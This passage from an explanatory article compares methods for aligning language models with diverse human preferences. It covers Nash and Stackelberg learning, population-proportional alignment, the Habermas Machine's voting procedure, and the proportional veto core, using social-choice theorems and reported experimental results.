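Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, in which the two players take turns. The Leader gives a response, then the Follower sees it and tries to improve on it. The Leader's best choice is the response that gets the largest share of the vote against its strongest rival. In the 40/35/25 population, A gets 40% against C, B gets 35% against A, and C gets 25% against B. The Leader therefore gives A, and the Follower replies with C.

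*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment, which uses the same three numbers differently. Everyone who ranks A first votes for A in every comparison, so A's lowest vote share is an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit.

The table shows what each method returns for this population, if nothing holds the model close to its starting point.

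| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs compared equally often | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg learning, first response | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stackelberg learning, revised response | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The reward model chooses B, which has the highest average win rate, while Nash learning chooses B least often. Population-proportional alignment reproduces the shares of first choices exactly, but it can't always do so from pairwise votes. If half of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the votes on every pair split evenly, and the method chooses B a third of the time although nobody ranks it first.

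Stackelberg learning suits products where a user can ask for another answer. In an evenly balanced cycle of three responses, a user who keeps asking the Follower to improve the last response sees all three within three tries, while three independent draws from the Nash mix include the user's favourite 70% of the time. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But the Follower got worse at following instructions that a program can check, scoring 61.9% against 67.5% for the starting model.

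### Different answers to the same question

Pásztor and colleagues object to random answers where users need consistency. Two people who ask the same question might get conflicting advice, and so might one person who asks it twice.

One reply is that the solution randomises only when no response beats all the others. If nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, the model never gives the incorrect one. When majority preferences form a cycle, a method that always gives one answer has to choose it by some other standard, or arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues see variety as an advantage on questions of opinion, because a single answer would suppress minority views. A developer could also draw a response at random once for each user and keep it, so that each person at least gets consistent advice.

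The mix is unbeaten only as a policy, before a response is drawn. After the draw, a majority always prefers some other response. In the 40/35/25 population, 60% of people prefer C if the model gives A, 65% prefer A if it gives B, and 75% prefer B if it gives C.

### A bare majority can still take everything

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, Nash learning always gives that one, just as a reward model would. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that this ignores the other 49%, and that a tiny change in opinion can reverse the outcome.

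Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution is less sensitive than a reward model to changes in the population. In their example of a nearly balanced cycle, a small change moves the solution's probabilities slightly but makes a reward model switch from one response to another. This stability lasts only while the cycle does. If 49% of people rank three responses ABC, 30% BCA and 21% CAB, the solution gives A a probability of 58%, B 2% and C 40%. If two people in every hundred switch from CAB to ABC, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's probability falls to zero.

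Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider following the majority a basic requirement, so they see this result as right. No method can meet both this requirement and the opposing one. If 51% of people rank A first and 49% rank B first, a method must always choose A to follow the majority, but must choose B at least sometimes to meet the other requirement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore adds a setting that gradually shifts its method from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

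In the paper's test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Nash learning's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 77% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being recommended. The proportional version beat a random film only 60% of the time, but each film's chance of being recommended was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first.

### Learning the preferences from noisy data

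The theory assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefers each response in every pair. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses treat the game as fixed and known, although in practice the model has to learn it from data. A small panel's votes can form a cycle that doesn't exist in the population, and a model trained on those votes might randomise when it should always give the Condorcet winner.

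Munos and colleagues reply that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which pairs the developer collects. A preference model can learn each pair separately, but for a pair that raters never compared, it has to extrapolate from similar pairs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* instead proposes a method that searches for informative responses during training, and tests it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

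Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption also makes training harder, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) considers the added difficulty worthwhile because it allows training to accommodate more kinds of preference. It cites the original summarisation experiment, in which an AI judge preferred the best Nash-trained model to a reward-trained one 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues themselves warn that the comparison wasn't fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

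### The pull towards the starting model

Like RLHF, Nash learning usually includes a penalty, $\tau$, for moving away from the starting model. Munos and colleagues include it because the preference model is likely to be most accurate for responses similar to those it learned from. The penalty also guarantees a unique solution, but this solution differs from the maximal lottery. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls this solution a quantal response equilibrium and notes that the Nash learning algorithms it discusses aim for it.

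With two responses, A and B, the penalised solution multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A by $e^{(P(A\succ B)-1/2)/\tau}$. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 10% of the time. With $\tau=0.1$, the trained model gives A 23% of the time, although A is the Condorcet winner. With $\tau=0.01$, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

Liu and colleagues' theorem holds in the limit as the penalty approaches zero, so a developer has to keep the penalty small compared with the margins between responses. Pásztor and colleagues tried penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in their small-model experiments, and 0.001 worked best.

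## Choosing one statement from unlimited candidates: the Habermas Machine and later methods

Nakamura's theorem assumes a finite set of candidates that the developer fixes before anyone votes, but a language model can always write another response. Capping the length keeps the number of possible texts finite but helps very little, because once there are as many candidates as raters, only a unanimity threshold guarantees an unbeaten candidate. The problem is hardest to avoid when a system must produce a single text for a group that disagrees.

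### Sixteen drafts for five people

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on thousands of people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

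1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 draft statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner of this simulated election.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, the machine writes revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those.
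6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members rank four statements in each round, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). Each statement is the best of 16 drafts, so the members see only four of the round's 64 candidates.

The model that predicts rankings is a reward model, which Tessler and colleagues trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike the reward models described earlier, it also takes the member's own opinion as input, so it scores the same statement differently for each person and preserves their disagreement until the vote.

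In a test with 75 groups, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professionals. In one of the main trials, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterwards. Agreement didn't increase in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

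In a group of five, majority voting can fail to produce a best option once there are three statements, so it can fail with both four and 16. To guarantee that at least one statement is unbeaten, a statement would need four of the five votes to beat another when there are four statements, and all five votes when there are 16. If five members ranked four statements at random, there would be no Condorcet winner 14% of the time. Real groups probably have a winner more often, because the machine writes every draft from the same five opinions and aims for wide approval. Google DeepMind has published the participants' feedback, so a researcher may be able to count the cycles, but nobody seems to have done so.

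### How the voting rule breaks a cycle

The Habermas Machine uses Markus Schulze's rule, which compares chains of majorities as well as direct votes. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines the margin of a majority as the difference between the votes on the two sides, and the strength of a chain as its smallest margin. One statement ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

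In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The chain from B through C to A has margins of three and seven, so its strength is three. The only chain from A to B is the direct one, with a strength of one, so B ranks above A. B's direct win over C has a strength of three, and the chain from C through A to B has a strength of one, so B also ranks above C and wins.

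Schulze's rule always produces at least one winner, however many candidates there are, and it picks the Condorcet winner if one exists. This doesn't contradict Nakamura's theorem, because a majority may still prefer another candidate to the winner, as in the example, where 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B.

In a group of five, the rule can't settle a three-way cycle by itself. A consistent ranking can support at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so five rankings give them at most ten votes in total. Each preference needs at least three votes for a majority, so at least two of the majorities are three to two. The weakest majority is therefore tied with another, and if the three statements beat all the others, at least two of them tie for first place. A further tie-break, such as a random draw, then has to choose.

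### Simulated votes and near-duplicate responses

Conitzer and colleagues propose using simulated votes for ordinary chatbot answers. When a user sends a prompt, the system would generate many responses, predict how a large, representative sample of people would rate each one, and return the winner. With 100 responses and 1,000 simulated people, one prompt would require 100,000 predicted ratings. A version that needs less computation runs the votes in advance and trains the model on the winning responses. The system could also select three winners and present them as a list of typical answers.

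A simulated panel can meet the theorem's conditions more easily than a real one. The set of responses is fixed, and each simulated rater scores every response, so no rater's preferences can form a loop. The theorem's limits then apply in full, so 1,000 raters choosing among 100 responses would need 991 votes to place one above another. Any cycle the system finds is in predicted preferences, which may differ from people's actual choices.

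Generating more responses also produces more near-duplicates, which can change the winner under some rules. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% against 26% for each floor. The Borda count is also vulnerable, as the paraphrase example in an earlier section showed.

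Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under Schulze's rule, ranked pairs and instant runoff, adding a clone of one option doesn't help or harm the others. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with this property so that similar statements wouldn't split the vote.

Two differently worded statements are rarely exact clones, because someone will usually rank a third statement between them. Delemazure proves that, with four or more candidates, none of the three rules is always safe against near-clones, even if only a tiny share of voters rank another candidate between the two. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

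### When options form a space

With unlimited candidates, a developer can count the ways statements differ instead of the statements themselves. One statement might support a policy more strongly than another, or put more weight on cost. If each such difference is a dimension, every statement is a point in a space.

Greenberg found the threshold that guarantees an unbeaten point in such a space. The space has to be bounded, include its own edges and contain every point between any two of its points. Preferences must change smoothly, and if a rater prefers two points to a third, the rater must also prefer everything between those two. With $n$ raters and $d$ dimensions, an unbeaten point exists for every profile exactly when the number of votes required, $q$, satisfies

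$$q > \frac{d}{d+1}\,n .$$

This is the earlier formula for finite sets with $d+1$ in place of the number of responses. The table compares the two for a panel of ten.

| Votes needed | Safe number of responses | Safe number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | any finite number | any number |

Simple majority voting therefore guarantees a best option in one dimension, where no statement beats the middle rater's favourite, but not in two or more. The exceptions are again panels of two, for which it guarantees a best option in any number of dimensions, and panels of four, for which it does so in two dimensions.

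An example in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) shows why the threshold can't be lower. Self-interested people vote on how to share a cake. If there are ten people, nine of them can always vote to take the slice of someone who has one and divide it among themselves. The choice has nine dimensions, because nine slices determine the tenth, so the formula requires more than nine votes.

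Opinions can produce the same instability. Suppose three people's favourite statements lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each person prefers statements closer to their own favourite. Every possible statement is off the line of at least one side. Moving it at right angles towards that line brings it closer to the favourites at both ends of the side, so a majority prefers the new statement. Every statement therefore loses to another, even with infinitely many to choose from.

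The same two people would also accept a move across the line, as long as the new statement is slightly closer to the line than the old one was. If the group starts at the centre of the triangle and votes for such a move across each side in turn, it can end up about twice as far from one member's favourite as it began and even further from the other two, so all three would prefer to go back to the start.

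The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting usually has no unbeaten option when people prefer options closer to their own ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions. Unless some point is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the result. McKelvey extended the theorem to more general preferences in 1979. *The Condorcet set* finds a version of the theorem for some decisions made up of linked yes-or-no questions, which are closer to how a group might assemble a policy statement.

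The Habermas Machine's cycle of criticism and revision could, in principle, drift in this way, especially over many rounds. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of final choices, but this doesn't rule out drift, because a majority also prefers each step on McKelvey's path. The finding that 96% of group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions is better evidence against drift. However, that range only measures agreement or disagreement with the question, so it wouldn't detect drift in other directions.

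### When 64% is enough

In ten dimensions, Greenberg's formula requires a majority of more than 91%. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that about 64% is enough in any number of dimensions if people's views are sufficiently similar.

Their result requires people to compare options in a regular way, for instance by distance from a favourite. It also requires the favourites to form one broad cluster. More exactly, the density of favourites must be concave, which means that the density halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) relaxed the concavity condition and showed that no 64% majority can beat the average person's favourite.

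To see why, suppose people compare the average position with some other option. A boundary halfway between the two separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. If we slide the boundary back until it passes through the average position, the other option gains supporters. Even then it has less than 64%, because no straight cut through the average position of such a cluster leaves more than that on one side. If favourites fill a convex region evenly, the largest possible share is

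$$1-\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d$$

which is 50% in one dimension, 56% in two and 58% in three. It approaches 63.2% as the number of dimensions grows.

The three people in the triangle violate the second condition. If a population splits equally into camps at the three corners, two camps together have 67% of the votes, enough to overturn any statement under a 64% rule. The guarantee is therefore weakest for divided populations, which most need help finding common ground. The guarantee also assumes a smooth spread of views across a large population, which five people can't form.

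Stability can also come from voters who are reluctant to change. Crès and Tvede consider people who support a change only if its direction is within a certain angle of the one they most want. They prove that if this angle is below 45 degrees for everyone, simple majority leaves some option unbeaten in any number of dimensions. Any two majorities share at least one member, who must support both changes, so any two winning changes from the same point are less than 90 degrees apart. This prevents successive votes from moving the group round in a loop. In the triangle, a move from the centre towards a side is 60 degrees away from the direction each of its two supporters most wants. With a limit below 45 degrees, they would no longer vote for it, and the centre would be stable.

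### A veto in proportion to a group's size

Schulze's rule lets a bare majority overrule everyone else, and Chooi and colleagues consider this a poor way to find common ground. But Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the statements. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. These averages don't guarantee that the minority in any particular group will have influence.

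Chooi and colleagues instead use the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under a majority or supermajority rule, only a group large enough to win the vote can reject a statement. Under Moulin's definition, a group of any size can, but the members of a smaller group must agree on more alternatives that they prefer. For example, a group of 30% of the voters can reject a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to that statement, and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the candidates. The proportional veto core contains every statement that no group can reject.

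For five people, the definition gives these requirements:

| Members who object | Alternatives they must all prefer, out of 4 statements | Out of 16 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot reject | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

With four statements, two people can reject one if both rank it last. Four people can reject a statement if they all prefer the same alternative to it, so every statement in the proportional veto core is also unbeaten when it takes four votes to beat a statement.

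The core always contains at least one statement, and a simple procedure finds one. With 16 statements and five people, each person in turn deletes the three remaining statements they like least. The one left at the end is in the core. A group could reject it only if the alternatives that all its members prefer to it outnumbered those they left undeleted. That can't happen, because each member deleted only statements they liked less than this one.

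The core can still be large. In Condorcet's cycle with three raters and three responses, it contains all three responses, because no two raters share a least favourite. Chooi and colleagues suggest using the Borda count to choose among the responses in the core.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to choosing several winners, which would suit a developer who wants a short list of statements.

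### How many statements are enough

For an unlimited set of statements, Chooi and colleagues replace the share of candidates with the probability that the language model writes them. A group that makes up a share $t$ of the population can reject a statement if its members all prefer a set of alternatives whose total probability exceeds $1-t+\epsilon$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ makes rejection slightly harder. Without it, the core can be empty, because there might be an endless series of statements, each rarer than the last and preferred to it by everyone.

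With the tolerance, at least a share $\epsilon$ of the statements the model writes are always in the core. If $\epsilon$ is 10%, a sample of 16 drafts has at least an 81% chance of including a core statement, and a sample of four has at least a 34% chance.

Identifying which statement qualifies takes many more samples. Suppose half the population prefers A to B, the other half prefers B, and the model writes one of them somewhat more often. Whether A or B qualifies can depend on which the model writes more often, and a developer needs a large sample to tell 55% from 45%. The number of samples required grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

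Their own method comes close to that limit. It samples a batch of statements, asks a randomly chosen person for their least favourite, deletes it, and repeats with other random people until one statement remains. For a tolerance of 10% and a 95% chance of success, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many answers, regardless of population size. People who find it hard to pick a least favourite from a long list can compare two statements at a time, but this takes far more questions.

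The choice of language model determines how much influence each group has. In one example from Chooi and colleagues, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If the sample contains 99 neutral statements and one insult, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under Schulze's rule, which treats the neutral statements as copies of one another. Under the proportional veto core, even a small minority can reject the insult, because nearly everything else the model writes is better for them. But if the model wrote insults half the time, the same minority could not reject it. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the population has to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

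### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on six political topics, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to simulate the voters. For each test, the model wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of different imaginary Americans and ranked them as 100 such people might. Each voting rule was given only 20 of the statements and 20 of the voters. The researchers then calculated the smallest tolerance at which the chosen statement would be in the core for all 100 voters. A lower tolerance is better, and zero means that no group can reject the statement.

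| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Borda count | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Schulze's rule | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Random statement | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Most first choices | 8.7% | 3.4% |

The veto rule's lead is unsurprising, since the rule is designed to meet the standard that the test measures. Schulze's rule did about ten times worse on average, but the gap was only half a percentage point, and a random statement came within 1.1% on every topic except abortion. The more telling result is that picking the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking at random. This is possible because a statement can be the favourite of a sizeable group and still rank near the bottom for everyone else.

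The veto rule scored close to zero with only 20 statements and 20 voters, which suggests that typical cases need fewer statements than the thousands the theory requires. One model wrote both the statements and the rankings, so its simulated voters may disagree in simpler ways than real people do.

The researchers also asked a model to write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. Given the 20 statements and the rankings, the model wrote statements that averaged 0.5%, about the same as Schulze's rule. It did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a model given only the topic scored 28%, compared with 18% for a random statement and 0.1% for the veto rule. Adding descriptions of the voters reduced the model's score to 11%.
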